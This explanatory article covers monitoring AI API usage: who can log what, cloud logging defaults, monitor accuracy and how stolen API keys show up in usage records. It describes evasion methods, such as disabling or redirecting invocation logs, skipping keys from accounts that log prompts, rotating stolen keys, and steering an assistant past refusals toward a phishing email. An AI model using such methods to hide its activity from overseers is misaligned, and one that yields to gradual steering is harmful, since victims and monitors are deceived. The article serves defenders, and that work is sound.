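# Monitoring and logging AI API usage: how abuse is detected and where visibility ends

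## Who takes part in an AI API call, and what can each of them record?

Monitoring AI API usage means recording the requests that software sends to hosted AI models and searching those records for signs of abuse. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program can ask another for something. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their most capable models rather than the models themselves. The buyer's software sends text over the internet and gets text back, and each request with its response is an API call. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* describes the technique as tracking request patterns, the distribution of inputs and the speed of use to find anomalies and produce evidence that a service is operating securely. How much anyone can find this way depends on which part of the call they handle, because a call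 usually passes through several companies' computers and none of them holds the whole record.

### The path of one call

Suppose a travel agency has a chat assistant on its website, and a traveller asks it to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday. The traveller is the end user. The agency is the customer, which holds the account and pays for the calls. The provider is the company that offers the model as a service and sets its usage rules.

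The agency's software puts the traveller's sentence into a larger request. Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the reference page for calls to its Claude models, lists the request's parts, which include the model's name, the messages so far, a limit on the length of the answer, descriptions of any tools the model may use, and an optional system prompt, which holds the customer's standing instructions. The text sent to the model is called the prompt. The request also carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can make calls at the account owner's expense. The service breaks text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and charges by the token. Anthropic's sample reply includes the answer, a message ID, the model's name, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens in and out.

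The model cannot change a flight itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that it can only emit a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Here, the call might be "change booking" with a reference number and a date. The agency's software carries out the operation in the airline's system, then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the result. This is the second API call prompted by the traveller's one sentence. The model then either writes a final answer or emits another tool call, which repeats the process. A model that runs in a loop like this and acts through tools is an agent, and the ordered record of everything it read, wrote and did in one task is its trace.

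The second request repeats the first because these calls are stateless, meaning the customer's software has to resend the conversation every time. This helps a monitor because the last call of a conversation contains most of what came before. But the customer's software composes the list of messages and could shorten or alter it.

A reseller may stand between the agency and the provider. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reseller checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, returns the answer and counts the tokens. The provider therefore sees the reseller's key instead of the agency's. The reseller can read the request despite encryption, because encryption protects each connection separately and the reseller decrypts the request before sending it on. According to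 *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a reseller can also change the instructions, choose another model or edit the response, and customers usually cannot inspect what it sends on. Some of these changes are an ordinary part of the service, such as converting one company's format into another's. When a request passes through several intermediaries, it may not be possible to tell from a faulty answer which of them caused the fault.

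The request ends at the host, which operates the machines that run the model. Often the provider is its own host. The large cloud companies also host models that others developed, and their contracts then determine who can see the calls. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, copies each provider's model into accounts that AWS staff operate. AWS's *Data protection* states that providers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' prompts and responses. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud on similar terms. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and Microsoft monitors for abuse.

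Even for a single model, who can see a customer's prompts and responses can depend on the cloud. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its model Claude Fable 5 on AWS. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the reviewing and Anthropic receives no content. On Google's cloud, customers must agree to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic to use the model, under the terms in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Microsoft also sells the model, but it runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

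### What each party can record

Metadata are facts about a call other than its text, such as the time, the account, the network address, the model and the number of tokens. A content log is a stored copy of the prompt and the response. A company can keep the metadata without storing the text. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) describes a setting that does this for calls through its gateway. OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, stores metadata for every request but normally keeps prompts only when the customer opts in.

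Metadata can reveal how an account is used even when the text is hidden. Xie and colleagues designed a relay that handles the text inside an enclave, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The owner would still see the length and timing of every request and response, the account, the provider, the token count and whether the client abandoned a request and retried. These details can show that an account is used through the night to process very long documents, but not what the documents contain.

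Metadata and content are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs may hold metadata derived from content, such as the output of a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. A score for "probably malware" describes the prompt without quoting it, and can be kept after the text is deleted. Where Anthropic runs Claude on Azure machines, it keeps any prompts and responses it retains on Azure, but classifier scores and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure.

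The end user's identity mostly stays with the customer. The provider knows the agency and its billing details, but has no reason to know who the traveller is. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it contains no name or e-mail address. The code lets OpenAI block one person, where it might otherwise penalise the customer's whole organisation. Vercel, which runs a gateway to several providers, also accepts such a code, so it need not be lost when an intermediary handles the call. Anthropic lets a customer attach a profile, which can represent an end user or, if the customer is a reseller, a company that buys Claude access through it. But the customer supplies the profile details, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* says Anthropic does not verify them.

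Two kinds of record, activations and host telemetry, exist only on the machines that run the model. Activations are the arrays of numbers that a model produces internally as it processes text. A monitor with access to them can use them as well as the text, but they are not returned with the answer. OpenAI, for example, may cache part of this internal state in encrypted form on the machines that hold the graphics processors, to avoid repeating work on the same prompt. Host telemetry records the machines' processor load, memory use, network traffic and administrator logins.

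Effects in the outside world are hardest for the provider to see. When the agency's software reports that the booking has changed, the provider receives a line of text saying so and cannot independently check it with the airline. Anthropic says tools of this type, which run on the customer's side, make up the vast majority of tool traffic. The company runs a few other tools itself, including web search and code execution, and can directly record what they do.

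The table shows what each party can technically record, but contracts often allow less. Under zero data retention, for instance, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses after the call, though its machines must still process the text during it.

| Party | Metadata | Content | End-user identity | Activations | Host telemetry | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
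| End user | Own sessions, roughly | Own messages and the answers displayed | Own | No | No | Whatever they notice |
| Customer | Own calls | Everything it sends and receives | Yes, if its users log in | No | No | Those of the tools it runs |
| Reseller | Every call it forwards | Everything, in readable form | Its own account holders; end users only if the customer names them | No | No | Only as tool results |
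| Provider on its own machines | Every call | Everything | Only what customers choose to send | Yes | Yes | Tool results, and tools it runs itself |
| Cloud host that operates the model | Every call on its machines | Everything | Its own account holders; end users only if the customer names them | Yes | Yes | Tool results, and tools it runs itself |
| Provider whose model a cloud company operates | Depends on the contract | From nothing to everything, by contract | Depends on the contract | No | No | At most tool results |
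| Owner of a locally run model | Every call | Everything | Yes, if users log in | Yes | Yes | Those of the tools it runs |

The customer can get slightly more information than its row shows, because providers share some metadata. Anthropic lets an organisation look up its token use by key and by model, down to the minute, so the organisation can compare those totals with its own software's records.

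The last row of the table covers an organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, making it customer, provider and host at once. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) advises the owners of such models to log prompts, responses, user IDs, timestamps and session data. Owners can also record activations and machine telemetry without anyone's permission. This is the best position for defending one's own network but the worst for everyone else, because no second company holds a copy of the records. If the owner is the one misusing the model, there may be no record that anyone else could search.

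### The kinds of abuse

A person who uses a stolen key is abusing someone else's account. The requests themselves may be harmless, for example if the thief only wants free translations, so the evidence tends to be in metadata, such as a network address the owner has never used.

With a malicious task, the problem is the content itself, such as a request for help writing malware or defrauding pensioners. The account may be genuine and its bills paid, and then its metadata look like any other customer's.

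Coordinated or fraudulent accounts are groups of accounts that one operator runs, often opened with false details, to get around a ban, a usage limit or a rule about which countries the provider serves. Each account may look ordinary by itself, so the evidence is in what the accounts have in common, such as a payment card or the timing of requests.

A distillation campaign collects a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to train another model. Distillation itself is a normal technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Any single question in a campaign can be one that a student or programmer might ask. The abuse lies in the total number of answers collected and in what the collector does with them.

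One operation can involve several of these parties. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI labs that buy access to Claude through proxy services. These services spread the traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts, partly on Anthropic's own API and partly on other companies' clouds. The Hacker News (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that one such network mixed its distillation traffic with other requests. Anyone monitoring only Anthropic's API or only one of the clouds can see only a fraction of the campaign.

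### Anomalies, monitors and their errors

Usage is anomalous when it departs from what is usual for an account or a service, and malicious when its purpose is harmful. A program with a bug that resends the same request ten thousand times overnight is anomalous but not malicious. The Alan Turing Institute gives a related example of a clinic that sends a diagnosis service an unusual volume of queries, which could be caused by misuse or by a fault in how two systems connect. A system that looks only for unusual behaviour will flag the buggy program, but it will miss a fraudster at a marketing firm who has the model write one deceptive letter a day, at the length and hour of the firm's normal copy.

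A monitor is a system that reads calls, or records of them, and flags suspected abuse. For example, Microsoft's monitoring of OpenAI models on Azure uses classifiers to rate how harmful each prompt and response is, and another component to look for patterns of abuse. A stateful monitor also uses evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works:

- recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases
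- false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Recall and the false-positive rate have to be considered together, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless. When abuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the people who review the flags. For example, if a service has a million conversations a day and 100 are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, and nearly half the flags would then be correct.

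Recall is the harder of the two to measure in live traffic, because nobody has a list of the harmful cases that the monitor missed. Developers usually estimate it on test sets where they know the answers, and the estimate is only reliable if the test cases resemble real abuse. Recall can also differ depending on whether cases are counted by call, conversation or account. If a fraudster makes fifty harmful calls and the monitor flags one, it has missed 98% of the calls but caught the account.

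## What should be logged, and what is missed by default?

A monitor can search only the records that someone has kept. By default, customers using Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds keep no copy of prompts and responses, and often have no record of who made a particular call. Turning logging on later does not recover earlier calls.

### Four layers of records

The travel agency from the earlier example could record its traveller's request in four places. If the agency reaches the model through a cloud company, that company's audit log lists operations in the agency's account, with the time, the identity used and the network address. It shows that the agency's software called a model, but not the text of the call. An invocation log holds that text. A gateway log comes from a server that an organisation places between its applications and the models. The agency's software can also write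 an application log, the only one of the four that can reliably record which traveller was logged in and whether the airline's system accepted the change.

Gateways are attractive because one server can produce the same kind of record for every model and provider. *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* lists what such a record can include: the user, the application, the model, the region, the cost, any tools invoked and the decisions of safety filters. Its author, Soto, works for Splunk, which sells log-search software, and reports no detection rates. A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it misses those made when an employee copies an API key into a private script that calls the provider directly.

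Tool calls need their own log because the customer's software carries them out. AWS also offers a gateway for tools, but the audit log captures its requests only if the customer turns this on and pays extra, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*. Even then, AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* explains that the service redacts the contents of requests and responses. An investigator would learn that an agent used a tool but not, for instance, which booking it cancelled, so the application has to record the arguments and the result.

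### What each cloud records by default

AWS sells access to models through Amazon Bedrock, and its audit log is called CloudTrail. Bedrock has two endpoints (web addresses where software sends calls), and their logging defaults differ. CloudTrail automatically records ordinary model calls to the bedrock-runtime endpoint, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. It records calls to Bedrock's agents, knowledge base searches and content filter results only if the customer turns on logging for them.

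The other endpoint, bedrock-mantle, accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies model calls to this endpoint as "data events", which CloudTrail charges for and does not log by default. The records also have a different source name, so a security team's saved search for the runtime endpoint will miss them even after the customer turns on logging.

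A separate setting controls the logging of prompts and responses. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that invocation logging is off by default, that the customer configures it region by region, and that it does not cover the bedrock-mantle endpoint. By default, a call to that endpoint therefore leaves neither an audit record nor a content log. On AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, the accepted answer to a question about such missing calls was to look in CloudTrail instead, but this works only for customers who have turned on data events.

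Azure keeps less by default. It automatically collects metrics, such as the number of calls and tokens per model, but these are totals that don't identify callers. Azure also generates a log entry for each request, but Microsoft says customers can save or search these entries only after they create a "diagnostic setting". Even then, the entries lack the text of the call, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, a guide from the log-search software company Elastic. To get the text, customers have to route calls through Azure API Management, a separate gateway product, and choose to log prompts and completions.

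Google Cloud always keeps an audit log of administrative changes. The audit log for model calls is off by default because it can generate a lot of data, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Logging the content of requests and responses is a separate setting, also off by default. Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes an option to log only a sample of requests to save on storage. For models that require customers to share prompts with Anthropic, the sharing does not depend on this setting, so Anthropic can receive a customer's prompts in real time while the customer keeps no log of them.

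| | AWS (Bedrock) | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Audit records of ordinary calls to bedrock-runtime | Totals of calls and tokens | Audit records of administrative changes |
| Customer must turn on | Audit records of calls to bedrock-mantle; prompts and responses on bedrock-runtime | A saved record of each call; prompts and responses, through API Management | Audit records of model calls; prompts and responses |
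| Limits on logged content | Text over 100 KB goes into separate files | Text over 32 KB is split; messages cannot exceed 2 MB | Request-response pairs over 10 MB are not recorded |

The size limits matter most for agents, because each call repeats the conversation so far. If an agent adds 8 KB of text at every step, the request reaches 40 KB by the fifth call, and Azure's gateway splits it into numbered pieces. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs* provides a query that rejoins them using a shared correlation ID. By the thirteenth call the request passes 100 KB, and AWS moves the text to a separate file in its storage service, S3, leaving a reference in the log entry. This preserves the text if the customer has set up S3 storage, but a search of the log entries alone will not find it. The request reaches Azure's 2 MB limit after about 250 calls and Google's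 10 MB limit after about 1,250. Google would then drop both the request and the response, so the log would have no record of the end of the task.

### One record, field by field

AWS publishes a sample invocation log entry. The table lists the entry's main fields and a question that investigators can use each one to answer.

| Field | Sample value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 15 January 2024, 12:00 UTC | When did the call happen, and was the application normally in use then? |
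| accountId, region | A 12-digit number; us-east-1 | Whose account made the call, and in which region? |
| requestId | A unique code | Which other records describe the same call? |
| operation, modelId | Converse; Claude Sonnet 4 | What kind of call was it, and does this application normally use that model? |
| identity.arn | The role "MyRole" and a session name | Which identity in the account made the call? |
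| requestMetadata | Team "orchestrator", environment "production" | Which team or product does the caller claim to be? |
| inputBodyJson | The request | What did the caller ask for? |
| outputBodyJson | The response | Did the model comply or refuse? |
| inputTokenCount, outputTokenCount | 25 and 150 | Is the call unusually large? |

Bedrock fills in every field except requestMetadata, which the caller can optionally supply. That field helps a company sort its own traffic, but it is weak evidence about an intruder, who can write anything there.

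The sample doesn't include the network address the call came from or the ID of the access key. The CloudTrail record has both, along with the software that sent the call, but it doesn't include the prompt. An investigator who wants to know both what someone asked and where the request came from needs to match the two records by request ID or, failing that, by time and identity. Similarly, the table for Google's content log has columns for the time, model, request and response, but none for the caller.

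Even with an identity, a record can leave an alert unresolved. Suppose the travel agency uses bedrock-runtime with the default settings, and one Monday it gets an alert that its chat assistant consumed nine times its usual number of tokens overnight. The CloudTrail records show the usual role, the address of the agency's own web server, the usual software and the usual model. The number of calls is normal, but the requests average 18,000 tokens instead of 2,000. (CloudTrail gives token counts for streamed calls, in which the answer arrives piece by piece, in a second event after each call, so an analyst who counts all the events will double the number of calls.)

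Several explanations fit. A traveller may have pasted in long documents to get free translations. A software update may have attached each traveller's whole booking history to every request. Or someone may have spent the night trying to make the assistant write fraudulent emails to hotel guests. The prompts would show which of these happened, and a code for each end user would show whether the long requests came from one person or from hundreds. The agency has neither, and the role is the same for every traveller because the agency's server makes all the calls. The agency can limit message length and turn on invocation logging, but these steps will only help if the pattern recurs.

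Azure's automatic metrics include a count of potentially abusive users. Customers can break this count down by region and model deployment, but not by user. If the count rises from zero to one, a customer knows that someone may be abusive but can't tell who from the metric.

### Signals from the whole application

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that records like these should be linked across every stage of an application. They assume that all complex software has faults, and that language models behave too unpredictably for the formal proofs engineers can give for some other components. A company should therefore expect its application to be compromised at some point and prepare to detect it. Detection is harder than in ordinary software, where failures tend to produce explicit symptoms, because a manipulated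 model may return a fluent answer with no error message. They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, the practice of continuously monitoring an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and responding to them.

Zhang and colleagues consider three alternatives to monitoring and conclude that all three need monitoring alongside them. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Guardrails, such as filters on prompts and answers, check one point in the process and can miss an attack spread over several. Alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave safely, is never perfect.

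The paper covers 14 categories of threat and lists records to watch for each. The category nearest to API abuse is misuse of the application, and the authors' example happens to involve a corporate travel assistant. A user asks it for a phishing email, supposedly for a security test. After several refusals, the user steers it towards the same goal by degrees. The authors suggest two signals for this:

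- near-duplicates of requests that the model has already refused
- sudden shifts of intent within a session, such as from ordinary questions to running code or seeking sensitive data

Other signals concern what the application does. If a payment tool usually handles sums under $1,000, a much larger request should stand out. So should an administrator-only action triggered by a user with few privileges. The paper also recommends tracking how often high-impact actions go ahead without human approval and how quickly they are reversed. Frequent quick reversals suggest that the automation is malfunctioning or that someone is exploiting it.

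To spot near-duplicates of refused requests, a monitor needs earlier requests in a comparable form, a record of which ones the model refused, and an identifier linking them to one user. Some gateways store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. A standard hash can only find exact repeats, because changing one word produces an unrelated code. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, would allow a monitor to compare similar prompts. However, storing embeddings is not as safe as deleting the text, because Zhang and colleagues list the reconstruction of text from embeddings as a threat.

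The case for linking records is convincing, since neither the phishing example nor the travel agency's alert can be resolved from a single call. The paper also calls monitoring, rather than more capable models, the main thing missing for trustworthy deployment, but its arguments do not establish this. They show that the alternatives are incomplete, but monitoring is incomplete too, and the authors have not built the system or measured its recall and false-positive rate. Honest users, such as a nurse asking about dangerous doses, also rephrase requests that a model has refused. The authors acknowledge that legitimate complex instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones. To limit delays, they recommend running fast fixed rules on everything and using a language model to examine only the risky or ambiguous cases.

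Some of the proposed signals, such as changes in activations and records of how graphics processors allocate memory, are also unavailable to a customer who rents a model. The paper states that "under purely black-box access, rigorous audit logging is infeasible", and calls on cloud companies to expose more signals. Customers can start with refusals, intent shifts and tool arguments, which they can log with black-box access.

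### Who can switch the logs off?

Anyone with permission to change the logging settings can hide later activity. On Bedrock, they could delete the invocation logging configuration, or overwrite it to send the logs somewhere the security team does not look, so that logging still appears to be on. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026), a detection rule, raises a high-severity alert for either change because a single action can disable every detection that relies on prompts and responses.

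The rule works because the change appears in CloudTrail, which is separate from the log being changed. Administrators also change these settings when they move logs to a new destination, so an alert does not prove an attack. Elastic advises checking whether the change was planned, whether the organisation owns the new destination, and whether the same identity had looked up the configuration beforehand, as intruders have done in some thefts of AI access. It also recommends limiting permission to change these settings to a few administrative roles. The role that the agency's chat assistant uses to call the model does not need that permission.

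Google Cloud customers cannot disable the log of administrative changes, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. When Permiso, a security company, examined the removal of audit logging across an entire Google Cloud organisation, it found an entry recording the removal and the types of log affected. But an alert triggered only when logging is turned off would miss a cut in the content logging sampling rate from 100% to 1%, so changes to the sampling rate and the logging destination deserve alerts too.

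AWS delivers invocation logs only to storage in the same account and region, so an intruder with full control of the account may be able to delete them. An organisation can reduce this risk by copying the logs to an account with different administrators.

None of these alerts will fire if nobody turned logging on, or if delivery fails without a change of settings. A simple check is to compare layers. If CloudTrail shows 10,000 successful calls to bedrock-runtime in a day and the invocation log has 6,000, something is missing. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar comparison between the events an application sends and those that reach the logging system.

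### The cost of keeping content, and the secrets in it

Content logs become expensive when each request repeats the earlier ones. The agent that adds 8 KB at each step produces 800 KB of new text over 100 calls, but its logged requests total about 40 MB, fifty times as much. A gateway could avoid most of this storage by saving only the new part of each request, provided it checks that the caller has not altered the earlier part.

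Sampling costs even less, but what it misses depends on the kind of abuse. With a random 10% sample, a single harmful call has a 90% chance of leaving no record. If a fraudster makes fifty harmful calls, the log has about a 99.5% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Sampling is therefore reasonable for finding heavy, repeated abuse, but poor for reconstructing one incident or tracing every action of an agent.

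Content logs also store whatever people type and whatever software attaches, including any secrets. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in readable form. The traveller has no reason to suspect a problem, but anyone with access to the logs can read the card details. Logs without prompts can hold secrets too. On bedrock-mantle, CloudTrail copies word for word any labels the customer attaches to a call, and AWS warns customers not to put credentials in those labels.

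The usual remedy is to remove sensitive values before saving the log. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks, and recording who opens the logs, since an employee who repeatedly looks up one customer may be misusing the logs. But masking can destroy evidence. If the software replaces every card number with the same row of asterisks, an investigator cannot tell whether one stolen card appears in forty conversations. Replacing each number with its own consistent code, and storing the key elsewhere, lets the investigator see that a card recurs without seeing its number.

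For an organisation like the travel agency, it makes sense to log metadata and a code identifying the end user on every call. It also makes sense to record the arguments and results of every tool that changes something. Metadata takes up little space, and without the user code, even a full set of prompts may not show which ones came from the same person. Full prompts and responses are worth keeping, in storage that few people can open, where misuse could do serious harm.

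## How do stolen API keys show up in usage records?

In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig gave the name LLMjacking to the theft of paid access to large language models (LLMs). Nearly every theft leaves some trace in the usage records, which may be 200,000 calls in two minutes or a single call from an unfamiliar region.

### From the first report to million-dollar bills

Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described Sysdig's first case. Intruders broke into a web server through a known flaw, took cloud credentials from it and tried to run Anthropic's Claude models on the owner's AWS account. Brucato estimated that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. This is a worst case, not a bill that anyone received. It assumes that the thief uses a full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, all day in four regions:

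500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports that the company detected more than 85,000 attacker requests to Amazon Bedrock over several months. Most days had only hundreds, but 61,000 requests came within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July, together about nine-tenths of the total.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) has since reported actual losses, drawing on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report as saying that some incidents cost over $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations lost up to $1m before they cut off the thief. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case in which the thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Companies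 are more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss, so these cases are a poor guide to the typical theft.

Much of the stolen access is for sale. Google calls gateways "LLM Mixers" if they pool stolen keys and sell access to them. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim was charged almost $1m. According to Google, some criminals break in and others run the gateways. But a suspiciously cheap service may not use stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes resellers that instead pool free credits from fraudulently registered accounts.

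### The trace of each stage

| Stage | What the thief does | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Copies a key from public code, an app or an infected computer | None |
| Validation | Tests what the key can do | Errors, requests to list models, checks of the logging settings |
| Activation | Turns on models the owner has not enabled | Access requests in the audit log |
| Use | Sends prompts | New addresses, regions, models or hours; often a jump in volume |
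| Resale | Puts the key behind a gateway | Many unrelated conversations under one key; sometimes the gateway software's name |

Leaking a key involves no API call, so the leak does not appear in usage records, but attempts to use the key follow quickly. For *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the security company Permiso deliberately published a key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and strangers tried it within minutes. In a similar experiment, Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* found that someone first tested a key after 17 minutes on average.

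Thieves often test stolen keys with calls that fail. The script in Brucato's case could check credentials for ten AI services without running a real prompt. On Bedrock, it sent a request with an impossible limit on the answer's length. An "access denied" error would have meant that the key could not use the model, while an error about the length meant that it could. CloudTrail recorded the error with the caller's IP address and software. A programmer's mistake can produce the same error, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of theft.

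The thieves in the first report used models that the owner had already turned on. By September 2024, Sysdig was seeing thieves turn on models themselves, and several of the victims in Google's 2026 report had never activated the AI services that the thieves used. CrowdStrike (2026) counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in one campaign. According to SiliconANGLE, the thief had first gained administrator privileges and submitted the form required to unlock the models, and the requests continued until the cloud service began limiting their rate. If a company does not use a cloud's AI models at all, an alert on activation is probably the best one it can set. The company doesn't have to estimate normal use, and the alert can fire before the expensive calls begin. Permiso also notes that some of the functions for requesting access are meant only for AWS's website, so a long-term key that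 calls them directly is suspect.

Prompts can reveal the theft while a stolen key is being used or resold. Permiso recorded over 75,000 successful calls in two days, almost all of them sexual role-play and almost all from one address in Moldova. Sysdig classed about 95% of the prompts it captured as role-play. These studies relied on prompt logs, so they probably miss most thieves who check for logging first. A popular gateway program does this by default, refusing to use AWS keys from accounts that log prompts.

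### What the decoy servers recorded

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) used a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers, to study how criminals find AI systems and resell access to them. For 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, the decoy imitated AI servers that their owners had left open to the internet, and it captured 35,000 attack sessions. The paper reports an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 over 40 days is 875 a day.

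Part of the activity was traced to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. Scanners first catalogued open servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines tied to the marketplace tested what the servers could do, partly by trying placeholder keys of the kind programmers use in tests. A server's owner can set an alert for those keys, because no real customer has a reason to send them.

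Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several actors, and the total is not a count of thefts. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files and databases. The decoy also imitated exposed private servers, which are a different weakness from a leaked key. The study is good evidence of an organised trade, but it cannot show how often thieves steal keys or how many victims notice.

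### Thieves who use the owner as cover

Some thieves want the key for their own attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes three such cases under its internal codes for groups of attackers:

- **GTG-50014** consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.
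- **GTG-50020** tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys. The attackers' own software then switched to those keys automatically and continued the attack on the vendor.
- **GTG-50029** was a single French-speaking activist who searched public software packages for exposed keys. The activist rotated among them, which mixed the malicious calls with those of the rightful owners, and ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

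Anthropic points out that a stolen key also hides the thief, because usage records attribute the activity to the key's owner. Rotating among stolen keys divides the extra calls among several owners, so each sees a smaller increase. The cases show that such thefts can last for weeks, but Anthropic doesn't report how many calls the thieves made or whether any owner noticed, so it's unclear how hard the thefts were to spot.

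### A baseline alert, worked through

A baseline alert compares current use with past use. Suppose the travel agency's key makes 4,000 calls a day on average, with a standard deviation of 400 (a measure of how far a day's count typically falls from the average). The agency sets an alert at three standard deviations above the average:

4,000 + 3 × 400 = 5,200 calls

If the daily counts follow a bell curve, normal use will set off the alert about once in two years. That is tolerable for one key, but a company with 1,000 keys would get more than one false alarm a day.

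If a reseller steals the key and adds 40,000 calls in a day, roughly the rate in Permiso's experiment, the total of 44,000 is 100 standard deviations above the average. Any sensible threshold will catch that, but how soon depends on how often the agency checks. At the rate in the Mandiant case, 500,000 calls in eight hours, a running count would pass 5,200 in about five minutes, while a report the next morning would reveal the theft only after the money had been spent.

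A thief who adds only 300 calls a day raises the average to 4,300, which is well within normal variation. The chance of an alert on any given day is 1.2%. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one alert is about 31%, compared with 4% if there were no theft.

Averaging over a longer period helps because random variation partly cancels out. If each day varies independently, the standard deviation of a 16-day average is 400 ÷ √16 = 100 calls, so the extra 300 calls are three standard deviations above normal. But this takes more than two weeks, and a busy holiday season or 7.5% growth in the agency's business would look the same. Volume alone is therefore a weak test for a small theft, and the agency needs to look at other fields in the record.

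| Signal | The agency's usual record | The quiet theft | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Ireland | Oregon | The agency added a backup region |
| Network | Its own web server | A rented server elsewhere | It moved to a new host |
| Model | One small model | A model it has never used | A developer is testing an upgrade |
| Time | Mostly 7 am to 11 pm | 2 am to 5 am | A new overnight job |
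| First actions | Calls its model directly | Lists the available models first | A new programming tool |

None of these signals is conclusive alone. A switch to a backup region could explain calls in a new region, but it would not normally also bring an unfamiliar network address, a new model and different hours of use. Some of these signals can be detected without a record of past usage volume. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when a long-term key lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. The rule works because most legitimate Bedrock applications use short-lived credentials.

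In an incident that AWS uses to teach investigators, an intruder took credentials from a flawed web server and made a model call of 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens, which is too small to trigger a volume alert. The records also showed a failed attempt to create a user called "adm1n", a move to a second region, a request to list models, and a server role that had no business reason to use AI. In another break-in, the intruder made only 13 model calls in about an hour, according to Rescana's *AI-Powered Intrusion Achieves Full Admin Access in 8 Minutes*. But those calls went to several companies' models, and eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* reports that the intruder operated through 19 identities.

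The agency can also compare the cloud's record with its own application log. If the cloud's record shows 4,300 calls and the application log shows 4,000, something else made the other 300, even if the total looks normal. This only works if the application logs every call, including automatic retries, and doesn't share its key with other legitimate users. It is the best check against a thief whose calls resemble normal use.

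### Who notices first, and why the bill comes late

The customer knows what its software should be doing, so it is better placed than the provider to notice unexpected use of a new region or model. The provider can notice patterns across customers that no single customer could see, such as the same attacker using several customers' keys. It can also check the prompts for abuse where its contracts allow it to read them. Okta reports that some AI providers detect this kind of abuse themselves, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards.

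A provider can detect an exposed key weeks before it blocks the key's misuse. AWS found Permiso's published key and sent a warning the same day, 25 June 2024. It restricted the key on 1 August, but the restrictions did not cover Bedrock at the time. AWS blocked the misuse on 6 August, about 35 hours after the number of calls rose into the thousands and 42 days after the first misuse. Permiso had left the key active on purpose, so the 42 days do not show how long an ordinary owner would take to stop the theft. An owner who read the first e-mail and cancelled the key could have stopped it that day.

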